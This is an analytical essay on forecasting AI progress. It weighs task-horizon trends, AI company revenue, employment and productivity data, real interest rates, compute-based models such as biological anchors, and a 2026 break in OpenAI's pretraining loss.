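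### Does longer mean harder?

The freelancers in the RLI reported how long each project took, but the results don't give a time horizon for work outside software. A time horizon is the project length at which the success rate falls to 50%, and the Center for AI Safety found that models do just as well on long projects as on short ones, or slightly better. For example, the models couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art that takes people hours.

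A much larger study found nearly the same pattern. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had 41 language models write answers to realistic examples of 6,648 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations. People with experience of the work rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 meant a manager would accept it without edits and 9 meant it was better than an average worker's. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, but only 27% scored 9.

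Task length made little difference to these ratings. If models succeeded at 60% of tasks of a given length, their predicted success rate on tasks ten times as long would be about 53%. Mertens and colleagues applied the same method to METR's data and found a slope four times as steep, which would cut the rate from 60% to 34%. Their own data showed no detectable decline in about half of the 22 job families. Legal work had the lowest success rate, 49.8%, but longer legal tasks were no harder for the models than shorter ones.

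One reason may be the study's design. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and answers were limited to 700 words. If a task takes a person 20 hours, mostly spent collecting information, the prompt removes the part that makes the task long. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that real work often depends on files, software and other people, which a single prompt leaves out. They also checked whether errors in the reported task lengths could have flattened the slope, and found that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5, which is implausible. The RLI doesn't share the study's main weakness, because it has no word limit and requires complete results, but success didn't fall with length there either.

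When the fitted curve is nearly flat, the horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to define it. In the third quarter of 2025, the best models in the study succeeded on about 70% of 90-minute tasks. Extending their curve to 50% gives a horizon of at least 1,000 hours, far longer than nearly every task in the data, while their 80% horizon was no more than about five minutes. Neither horizon is a good measure of how useful the models were.

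The doubling time is just as misleading. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the task length for a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's chart. But their curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat, so a small rise in success greatly increases the task length for a given rate. The same rise on a curve as steep as the one they fitted to METR's data would have given a doubling time of roughly ten months.

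For this reason they prefer to measure progress by success rates, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. That multiplies the odds of success by about 1.4 to 1.5 a year, whereas a four-month doubling time on METR's tasks implies that the odds grow roughly sixfold. Disagreement among raters probably hides some of the improvement, and the newest models in the study are more than a year old, but the difference is large. A reader who saw only the two doubling times would conclude that AI was improving faster at office work than at software.

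### Can office work be turned into software tasks?

Reinforcement learning on code may also teach skills that are useful elsewhere, such as planning, checking results and recovering from mistakes. And a lot of office work can be done by writing programs. An agent can write code to build a financial model, design a machine part or draw an animation. If most work can be done this way, horizons measured on software tasks are also evidence of how well agents can do many other kinds of work.

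The RLI provides some support for this. In the July tests, the models ran in Claude Code and Codex, the tools programmers use, with the added ability to see the screen and click. These agents completed jewellery designs and advertisements well enough to beat every earlier score, although most of their work was still not good enough for a client. Anthropic also says Fable 5.2 makes animations and educational videos with sound by writing code.

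Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the new model on 9 November, also reports higher scores in very different fields. Compared with Fable 5.1, the model's score rose from 56% to 70% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE, from 18% to 41% on the RLI, and from 28% to 65% on a test of controlling simulated robots. Scores would rise together like this if skills transfer between fields, but also if Anthropic had trained the model on each kind of work separately.

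Comparisons between different companies' models give less support to the argument that skill at software transfers to other work. On FrontierSWE, GPT-6 Astra is only four points behind Fable 5.2, yet it completes half as many RLI projects. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is nine points behind Fable 5.2 on the same coding benchmark but slightly ahead of it on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. So a model's skill at software doesn't reliably predict its skill at other work. It may still be a rough guide to the direction of progress, since models have been improving at both.

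Converting work into code also can't supply a missing standard of quality. An agent can write a program that draws a ring, but somebody still has to judge whether the ring is attractive. Scale Labs found that 46% of early agents' failed projects were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete. Missing files and videos that stop halfway are similar to software errors, and training on code should help prevent them. Poor taste in design might take longer to fix, and the rapid rise in RLI scores could slow once the easier failures are gone.

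### Physical work

Self-driving had by far the slowest growth in METR's comparison, and robots in general seem to be spreading slowly too. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, and that these tasks take up 34% of all working hours. Every year, robots become able to do about 2% of the physical work they couldn't do before. At that rate, halving the physical work that robots can't do would take 34 years.

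Price is an even bigger obstacle. Robots are cost-competitive with people for 0.3% of job tasks, and if prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Better AI could speed this up, and the jump in Fable 5.2's score with simulated robots is a reason to take that possibility seriously. But a model can improve in simulation without making motors and sensors cheaper.

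### From a software horizon to other forecasts

For AC, the choice of field is a minor problem, because the milestone concerns software engineers.

Research automation also requires research taste, and nobody has measured how fast AI is improving at that. METR notes that the date of automation probably depends on how fast AI improves at the last skills to be automated. If AI's coding reached the necessary level in 2028 and its research taste did in 2031, SAR would arrive in 2031, even if the software trend had predicted the coding date correctly. The software horizon is therefore more useful for ruling out very early dates for SAR than for estimating the expected date. Ruling out early dates this way still assumes that research can't be automated until AI can do long software tasks.

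For most paid work, success rates are a better starting point for a forecast than task horizons. If the odds of success on the RLI keep rising as fast as they have since October 2025, the best score will reach 90% in about ten months (September 2027). At the slower pace of the models other than Fable 5.2, it would take 14 months (January 2028). Both dates are much earlier than the projection by Mertens and colleagues, who expect success rates of 88–97% on their text tasks by 2030. The RLI dates could easily be too early, because the last projects to be solved may pose problems that the earlier ones didn't. They also apply only to digital projects with a written brief, so a forecast for most paid work has to add time for jobs that depend on clients, colleagues or physical labour.

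## What do revenue and economic statistics show?

If AI can do more and more paid work, the effects should eventually appear in company accounts, payrolls and national statistics, though much sooner in some of these than in others.

| Signal | What it measures | How soon it would register a change |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' revenue | What customers pay for AI | Weeks to months |
| Adoption surveys | How many people or firms use AI at all | Months |
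| Employment in exposed jobs | Whether employers need fewer people | Months to years |
| National productivity | Output per hour across the economy | Years |
| Long-term real interest rates | What investors expect of future growth | In advance, if investors see it coming |

### AI companies' revenue

According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. It grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow 7.5-fold in 2026. Very few technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue double it in a year.

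Growth has slowed since then. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from Anthropic's stock-market filing that its revenue reached $17 billion in the three months to September, twelve times the figure a year earlier. But quarterly growth was 47%, down from 144% in the previous quarter. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. At that quarter's rate, the two companies' combined revenue would grow about 4.8-fold a year, roughly the pace of 2025.

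OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. Forlini (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the company's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and 20% below its target. Two flat months at one company are weak evidence about AI as a whole, because customers can switch to a competitor, and Google's newest model was gaining market share at the time.

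A run rate is also a loose measure. Companies calculate it by scaling up revenue from a recent period, which can be a quarter or a single day, to a full year. OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculates its run rate. The two companies also follow different accounting rules, which makes their figures even harder to compare. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its share.

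Revenue is useful to forecasters because customers are spending their own money, so nobody has to decide whether a benchmark resembles real work. But revenue can grow because AI is improving or because more people are discovering what it could already do. You and Bye point out that growth from wider adoption usually slows after a few years. One explanation they give for the 2026 surge in revenue is that coding agents became good enough for wide use around the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Something similar happened with ChatGPT, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 but only threefold in 2024. If coding agents caused the surge, revenue is mostly further evidence about software and can't confirm that the horizon trend holds for other work.

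### From revenue to an Automated Coder

To estimate the date of AC from revenue, the AI Futures Project goes through three steps. The first is to fit the leading AI developer's annual revenue, R, as an exponential function of its capability score on the ECI, E:

R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15)

R₀ and E₀ are today's revenue and score. The 15 is used because revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The second step is to project the ECI forward. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which would imply 8.6-fold revenue growth a year. Like effective compute, the ECI lets the forecast reflect any slowdown in chip spending. The last step is to guess the leading company's revenue when it first has an Automated Coder.

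The forecasters don't trust the fit completely. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expect this to slow, and their median for current growth is five- to sevenfold a year. The next table shows how much the date depends on the growth rate and on the guess in the last step. It starts from Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, at a rate of $68 billion a year, and dates it to mid-August 2026. The three revenue levels are illustrations, not the forecasters' estimates.

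| Revenue when AC arrives | 10x a year | 6x a year | 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | April 2027 | June 2027 | December 2027 |
| $1 trillion | October 2027 | February 2028 | January 2029 |
| $3 trillion | April 2028 | September 2028 | January 2030 |

There is very little evidence about which row is right. Suppose the world has 30 million programmers who each cost $50,000 a year, or $1.5 trillion in total. An AI company that could replace them might charge a fifth of that, or $300 billion. It might instead earn several trillion, because an AI that good at coding would be useful for much else, or less than $300 billion, because it kept the system for its own research. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views when it chose such numbers, though it tried not to look at the results first.

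The fit also depends on the company. Epoch AI calculates that since each company's revenue passed $1 billion, Anthropic's has grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold. At 14 ECI points a year, OpenAI's revenue would take 26 points to grow tenfold. The figure of 15 points fits Anthropic, which was catching up with a larger rival for most of that time. OpenAI led at the start of 2025 with about $5.5 billion in revenue, and Anthropic led by the end of July 2026 with $65 billion. The leading developer's revenue therefore grew twelvefold over about 22 ECI points, or tenfold for every 21. At 14 points a year, it would grow nearly fivefold annually, which is at the bottom of the range the forecasters chose.

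Since the ECI has risen in nearly a straight line, anything that grew exponentially over the same period would fit it well. The fit therefore can't establish that capability determines revenue. Other factors seem to matter a lot, because the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic have about the same ECI score, yet one company earns far more than the other.

Revenue also depends on how a company divides its computing power. If Anthropic went from using 30% of its chips to serve customers to using 60%, it could double its revenue without a better model. On the fitted curve, that would look like a gain of 4.5 ECI points, or almost four months of progress. A shift toward research is more worrying for the method. As a company gets close to AC, its chips may become more valuable for research than for serving customers, and its revenue could level off just as its AI was improving fastest.

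Price cuts and discounts explain only a small part of the slowdown. In its filing, Anthropic says they reduced quarterly revenue by about $600 million. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. A shortage of computing power may explain more. According to Nolan, Anthropic bought capacity on short contracts that cost significantly more than its long-term ones, and its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. A company rarely buys capacity at higher prices unless it has more customers than its own chips can serve. In that case, the slower growth reflects how fast Anthropic can get chips and is not a sign that AI has stopped improving.

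The method still has some value despite these problems. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a guess that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by 15 months. Raising the required task horizon from a work week to a work year delays the date from a horizon extrapolation by about 20 months at METR's current rate. So the revenue method is about as uncertain as the horizon method, and it uses a different kind of data. But when Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts in November, none of the simple models they listed used revenue.

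### Adoption, jobs and productivity

Surveys that count AI users are a poor guide to how much work AI does. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) cites a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. In mid-2025, about 9% of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Such counts treat a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that has handed most of its programming to agents.

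The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is a fall in employment among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. It found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The cause is hard to establish because interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The study compared workers within the same firm to remove some of these influences, but a firm that wants to save money for reasons unrelated to AI may also stop hiring beginners first.

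Broader studies from the same year found little effect. The Budget Lab at Yale University reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet spread. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Both results are compatible with the finding about young workers, because young workers are a small part of the workforce. All these data predate the coding agents that may have caused the revenue surge of 2026, so they can't show whether that surge led to job losses.

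National productivity is the least sensitive of the signals. American output per hour was 1.9% higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, slightly below the average of 2.1% since 1947. Even a much larger AI industry would be hard to detect in this number. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, which is less than 0.2% of world output. If customers gained five dollars of output for every dollar they spent, an extraordinary return, the total gain would still be under 1% of world output, or about 0.2 percentage points a year if it built up over four years. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI.

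Much of the benefit may also come late, because companies need time to reorganise around AI tools. Even among programmers, a large rise in code led to a much smaller rise in released software. Flat productivity figures are therefore to be expected at this stage whether or not AI is about to transform the economy, so they should hardly change a forecast.

### What interest rates imply

Interest rates don't have this delay, because they depend on what investors expect. In January 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that investors were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years. If people think they will soon be much richer, they have less reason to save, and borrowers have to offer more to attract their money. If people think they may soon be dead, they have little reason to save either. Both beliefs should raise real interest rates, meaning rates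 after inflation. A standard model gives

r = ρ + g/σ + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer consumption now to consumption later, g is the expected growth of consumption, σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. With ρ at 1%, σ at 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30% a year, it would be 31%.

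Real investors are unsure, which weakens the signal. A bond's price is an average of its value over possible futures. In a future where everyone is either very rich or dead, an extra dollar is worth almost nothing, so a probability p of such a future before the bond matures can lower its price by at most a fraction p. For a bond that matures in T years, this raises the annual yield by at most −ln(1 − p)/T.

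| Probability of explosive growth or extinction before the bond matures | Largest rise in a 10-year yield | Largest rise in a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |
| 50% | 6.9 percentage points | 2.3 percentage points |

In 2025 the US government's inflation-protected bonds yielded about 2% over ten years and 2.5% over thirty. Nobody knows what these yields would have been without AI. They were below zero in 2021, and most of the rise came in 2022 and 2023, when the US central bank was raising rates to fight inflation. The yields are consistent with investors giving transformative AI a 10% chance, but it is hard to believe that investors gave it a 50% chance within ten years. Lifland and colleagues now put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, assuming no deliberate slowdown. If investors agreed, and expected explosive growth or catastrophe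 to follow within the decade, ten-year yields could be 4 to 10 percentage points higher than they would otherwise be.

Changes in yields fit the theory no better. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term bond yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, a fall means investors expected less growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. But AI could also lower yields by making workers fear for their jobs, since people who expect to lose their wages save more. The standard model leaves this out because it treats the whole population as one person with one income.

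The other reply is that investors may be wrong. In 2020, American share prices kept rising until they reached a record on 19 February, weeks after doctors had warned of a pandemic. Chow and colleagues answer that anyone who knows better can profit by betting against long-term bonds, and such bets should push yields up. But no one could collect the winnings if AI killed everyone, and they would hardly matter if it made everyone rich. An investor therefore gains only if other investors change their minds before either happens, and may have to bear losses for years.

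Stock investors react quickly to news about AI. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell by 12% on the day of the reports about OpenAI's revenue, according to Forlini. But a share price depends on one company's profits, and it can rise or fall sharply even if investors have no view on whether the whole economy will grow by 30% a year. Low real rates are a good reason to doubt forecasts that give a very high probability to explosive growth within ten years. They provide almost no evidence about AC, because a company could replace its own programmers without the rest of the economy growing any faster.

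### Does AI have to spread before it matters?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that economic effects will be slow however capable AI becomes. They separate progress in AI methods from the building of useful products and the adoption of those products. Each stage has its own pace, and adoption is limited by how fast people and organisations can change their habits, rules and working arrangements. Adoption is slower still in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous. Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. Productivity took about 40 years to rise because the gains came from redesigning factories around many small motors.

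The revenue figures are some evidence against the strongest version of this view. In 19 months, the amount customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $6.5 billion a year to more than $100 billion a year. Software needs no new wiring, and a company can start using an agent in an afternoon. But buying access to a model is the easy part of adoption, and with electricity, companies bought motors decades before they saw the benefit.

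Another reply is that diffusion is slow but this doesn't matter for AI research, because an AI company can use its own model on the day it is finished, without approval from a regulator or a hospital's purchasing committee. METR estimates that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic, which employs too few people to affect any national statistic. If AI can automate AI research, the decisive change could happen inside a few companies while national employment and productivity look normal.

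This reply leaves out how the computers will be paid for. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can't pay that without far more customers, or investors who expect them. But both Anthropic and OpenAI could keep going through a bad year. Only $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the next 12 months, and it had access to $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit at the end of September. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year and has $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate.

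Weak economic statistics should barely change a forecast of AC or SAR in 2027 or 2028, since the AI companies can already pay for the computing power they will use by then. If revenue stalled at several of them for a year or more, investors would fund fewer data centres, so forecasts that put those milestones in the 2030s should move later. The same applies to TED-AI. That milestone is defined by what AI can do, not by who uses it, so low adoption alone is no reason to expect it later.

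Revenue and economic statistics are a much stronger test of forecasts about the economy itself. Suppose someone predicts that AI will do most paid work by 2030. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled every year from its third-quarter rate of $108 billion, it would reach almost $9 trillion by August 2030, about 7% of today's world output. Competition could make AI so cheap that it did far more work than this revenue suggests, but then employment and productivity would have to change dramatically well before 2030. If both still look ordinary at the end of 2028, the predicted date should move years later, even if task horizons have kept doubling on schedule.

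## What do compute-based forecasts add?

AI companies spend much of their revenue on computing power, and an older family of forecasts starts from that computing power instead of from tasks. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute a milestone requires, projects how fast the supply will grow, and reads off the date when the supply meets the requirement. If the requirement is R, today's largest training run has effective compute E, and E grows by g factors of ten a year, then

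years to wait = log₁₀(R/E) / g

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result almost threefold a year. Together, these trends increase effective compute slightly more than tenfold a year, so g is about 1. A milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute would be three years away. The growth rate is based on years of data, but the compute requirement is a guess because nobody has built the system in question.

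### Requirements taken from biology

The best-known example is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report that Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. TAI, or transformative AI, means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2020 there was no good way to measure how close language models were to TAI, so Cotra used biology, where general intelligence already existed, to estimate what TAI would require.

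| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs from birth to adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a network about as powerful as a brain, with feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
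| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since they first evolved, about 10⁴¹ operations | 10% |

The other 10% was for the possibility that none of these would be enough. "Horizon" here means the amount of experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. The word has a different meaning on METR's chart.

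The median forecast was about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved it to about 2040. She now used a lower threshold, AI that automates AI research, and thought it more likely that training with quick feedback would be enough.

The evolution anchor is 17 orders of magnitude higher than the lifetime anchor, so at today's pace, choosing one over the other moves the forecast by 17 years. The lifetime anchor, taken literally, has also proved too low, since GPT-4's training in 2022 used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Cotra expected machines to learn less efficiently than children and adjusted for that, but the size of the adjustment was also a guess.

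Cotra's assumptions about the supply of compute also did worse than one might expect. Cotra assumed that after 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years, and that hardware and algorithms would each become twice as efficient about every two and a half years. Together, these imply that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. A ten-billion-fold increase takes 25 years at that rate and ten years at the recent rate. A forecaster could therefore have kept all of Cotra's compute requirements and still reached much earlier dates by updating only the growth rate.

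### Letting automation feed back

Cotra's main calculation treated the supply of effective compute as given, but AI that can do some research will increase it. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) models this effect. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy and in research on chips and algorithms. Research then speeds up, effective compute grows faster, and the share rises again. Tasks that AI can't yet do slow this process, because doing more of the other tasks is a poor substitute for them.

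Davidson's central guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, full automation of cognitive work would take 10³⁶ operations, and AI able to do a fifth of that work would take 10,000 times fewer. The model mainly estimated the time between those two points, and Davidson gave roughly even odds that it would be under three years. The model is therefore more relevant to forecasts of the gap between AC and TED-AI than to forecasts of when AC will arrive.

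Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the decision to invest in AI. In Davidson's model, investment jumps once AI becomes impressive enough, whereas in GATE a single decision-maker weighs consumption today against later growth when choosing how much to spend on chips, training and research. Automation raises output, and some of that output funds more computing power. Under the default settings, the optimal choice is to spend trillions of dollars a year on AI straight away, far more than anyone was spending in 2025. Real investors have to worry about who will collect the returns and whether the model's assumptions are right, so GATE is better for studying how investment and automation affect each other than for predicting when AI will reach a milestone.

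### How horizons entered a compute model

Compute models and horizon extrapolation are only partly competing methods, because the AI Futures Model of December 2025 uses horizons to estimate the required compute, which Cotra estimated from biology. The model relates the horizon to effective compute, estimates the horizon that AC requires, and converts that horizon into a requirement for effective compute.

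Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and horizons double every 3.6 months. Horizons then also grow about tenfold a year, in proportion to effective compute. If AC requires a horizon of one work year, 74 times as long as 27 hours, it requires 74 times as much effective compute, which would be available in 22 months. Plain extrapolation necessarily gave the same result, because the compute-based calculation converts months into effective compute and then back again at the same rate.

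The two forecasts differ only when the supply stops following its past trend. The AI Futures Model calculates the supply from projections of chips and researchers. In the model, coding labour from people and AI agents combines with computing power for experiments to improve the algorithms, and research taste determines how much each experiment yields. As agents take over more of the coding, algorithms improve faster, which a straight line on METR's chart leaves out. In August 2026 the forecasters also began to account for the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from a better algorithm, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in their forecast.

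Using horizons this way greatly narrows the range of estimates for the effective compute AC needs. Forecasters who disagree about whether AC needs a work week or three work years differ by a factor of 150, or 2.2 factors of ten, compared with 17 factors of ten for the biological anchors. But this assumes the link between horizons and effective compute holds far beyond the data. If each doubling of the horizon took 10% less effective compute than the one before, a work year would need 28 times today's effective compute instead of 74, and the horizon would become infinite at 1,000 times.

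Partly because people disagree so much about that curve, the August version can also set the requirement from uplift, in which case a compute model needs no time horizon. It assumes that uplift minus one, the part of the speed-up that AI adds, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo set uplift at 2x at the time and 20x for AC, with uplift minus one doubling every five months. It then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

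### A shorter chain

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a model that METR describes as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. According to METR's *Notes* page, it has only eight parameters and predicts that AI will have automated 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

Kwa's model goes straight from effective compute to the share of the work that AI can do, f:

f = σ(v × (ln E − ln E₅₀))

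E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI does half the work, and v sets how quickly AI takes over the rest. If AI does a share f of the work and people do only the rest, each researcher gets through 1/(1 − f) times as much. At 99% automation, that is 100 times as much work. Under the square-root rule that Cotra used for Anthropic, that increase in labour speeds up algorithmic progress tenfold if experiments get no extra computing power.

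This avoids having to decide which horizon counts as an Automated Coder (AC), but v is just as hard to know. If v is 1, going from automating half of research and development to automating 99% takes 99 times as much effective compute, or two years if effective compute grows tenfold a year. If v is 0.5, it takes almost 10,000 times as much, or four years. These values are illustrative, and feedback would shorten both periods. AC concerns only coding, while 99% of research and development includes much of the judgement that SAR requires, so a 2032 forecast for 99% automation doesn't contradict a 2028 forecast for AC.

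### What happens if compute slows down?

A compute-based forecast can be wrong because it misjudges how much compute a given level of AI capability requires, even if it predicts the growth in compute correctly. Extrapolating the task-horizon trend doesn't require that estimate, but it assumes that the inputs behind past growth will keep growing. They can't keep growing at the same rate for very long. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a run would rise from $1 billion to about $80 billion in five years.

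The next table uses the example in which horizons grow in proportion to effective compute, and assumes that the growth rate of effective compute (in factors of ten a year) halves at the end of November 2027. The last row is for a requirement of 100,000 times today's effective compute, which is the kind of requirement biology might suggest.

| Requirement | Steady growth | Growth halves after a year | Delay |
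|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 9.5 months | 9.5 months | none |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 33 months | 10 months |
| Three work years (6,000 hours) | 28 months | 44 months | 16 months |
| 100,000 times today's effective compute | 5 years | 9 years | 4 years |

A forecaster with a compute model can account for a slowdown in compute growth as soon as companies cancel chip orders. Someone who only extends METR's chart has to wait until horizons fall visibly below the trend line, which could take more than a year. This delay makes no difference to forecasts of when agents will reach a horizon of one work month, but for forecasts of anything in the 2030s it may matter more than all the disputes about how METR measures horizons.

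AI progress depends on better data and model designs as well as chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times a year. Epoch AI's estimate is much higher, at almost threefold a year, but small models trained with public methods and data may not show what the leading companies achieved. Patel and Han also suspect that better data matters less for large models. If it does matter for them, progress could stall once companies have cleaned up the whole internet, unless text written by AI can take its place, which Patel and Han did not test.

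A single number for training computation also doesn't describe today's models very well, because companies now spend heavily on reinforcement learning as well as on pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown that would come from reinforcement learning alone, so a forecaster who watched only the total would miss it.

### The break in pretraining loss

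In November 2026, OpenAI published data on the pretraining stage alone. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed it as a shared measure of progress. Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it hasn't seen (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). It is also called pretraining loss, and lower is better.

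overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's main figures. The last column converts them back into a typical probability, e raised to minus the loss.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
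| Future models from which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes under five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other reasonable fits make the recent fall four to ten times as fast as before.

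Part of this may be a measurement problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and points out that the test text is code, which makes up more of newer models' training data. Mowshowitz doubts that artefacts explain the break. The change in tokens, at least, happened two years before the 2026 break, too early to have caused it.

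A more serious objection is that the break may be a one-off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman of OpenAI similarly described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026. If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either line. Loss fell by about 0.06 a year from GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to the model at 0.76. At that rate, the step to 0.70 takes a year.

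Anthropic's data fit gw's account fairly well. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had never flattened out as OpenAI's had. The two companies tested on different text, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

### Why do other measures show no break?

Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 3.6 months, whereas one might expect them to start doubling every couple of weeks if pretraining sped up sevenfold. Neither the ECI nor METR's own combined score, the METR Capability Index, shows a break at the corresponding time.

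On 5 December, METR published a possible explanation in a research note, a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output, for example by reasoning at length before answering. Benchmarks let them write a lot, so both abilities raise scores, while log-perplexity measures only prediction. METR thinks the balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models. Scores could therefore have kept rising steadily while the source of the gains changed. This would be fairly easy to test, because the trend in scores should break if the same models have to answer with very little output.

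There is good evidence that capability can grow even when loss doesn't fall. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At about 14 points a year, the difference is 19 months of progress, and much of it came from reinforcement learning.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how common this is, using 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on the ECI, which is 52% (95% interval 35–75%) of the yearly gain made by the best open models overall. The result barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code, which weakens Ord's second criticism, at least for these models.

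We can use such shares to estimate how big a break to expect. If pretraining used to supply a share s of progress and now advances seven times as fast, while everything else continues as before, total progress becomes 1 + 6s times as fast. With Ivanov's figures, s is about 0.48, so the ECI should now be rising nearly four times as fast. That would have added about 30 points to the usual ten between February and November, which would have been easy to see.

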